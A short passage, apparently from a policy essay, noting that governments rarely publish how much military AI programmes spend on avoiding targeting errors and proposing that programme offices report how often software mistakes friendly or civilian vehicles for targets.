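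China and Russia publish almost nothing about what they spend on preventing such failures. Even American budgets seldom separate safety from performance, and some are secret. For example, the cost of making a missile recognise a bus is included in the missile's total cost, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether the developers spent more on avoiding buses or on finding tanks.

For AI, no public data series breaks down spending, test hours or error rates by who would suffer from an error. GAO's October 2026 survey of 10 projects did not include this breakdown. A programme office could produce one fairly easily by reporting how many of its test images show friendly vehicles, how many show civilian ones, and how often the software mistakes each for a target.
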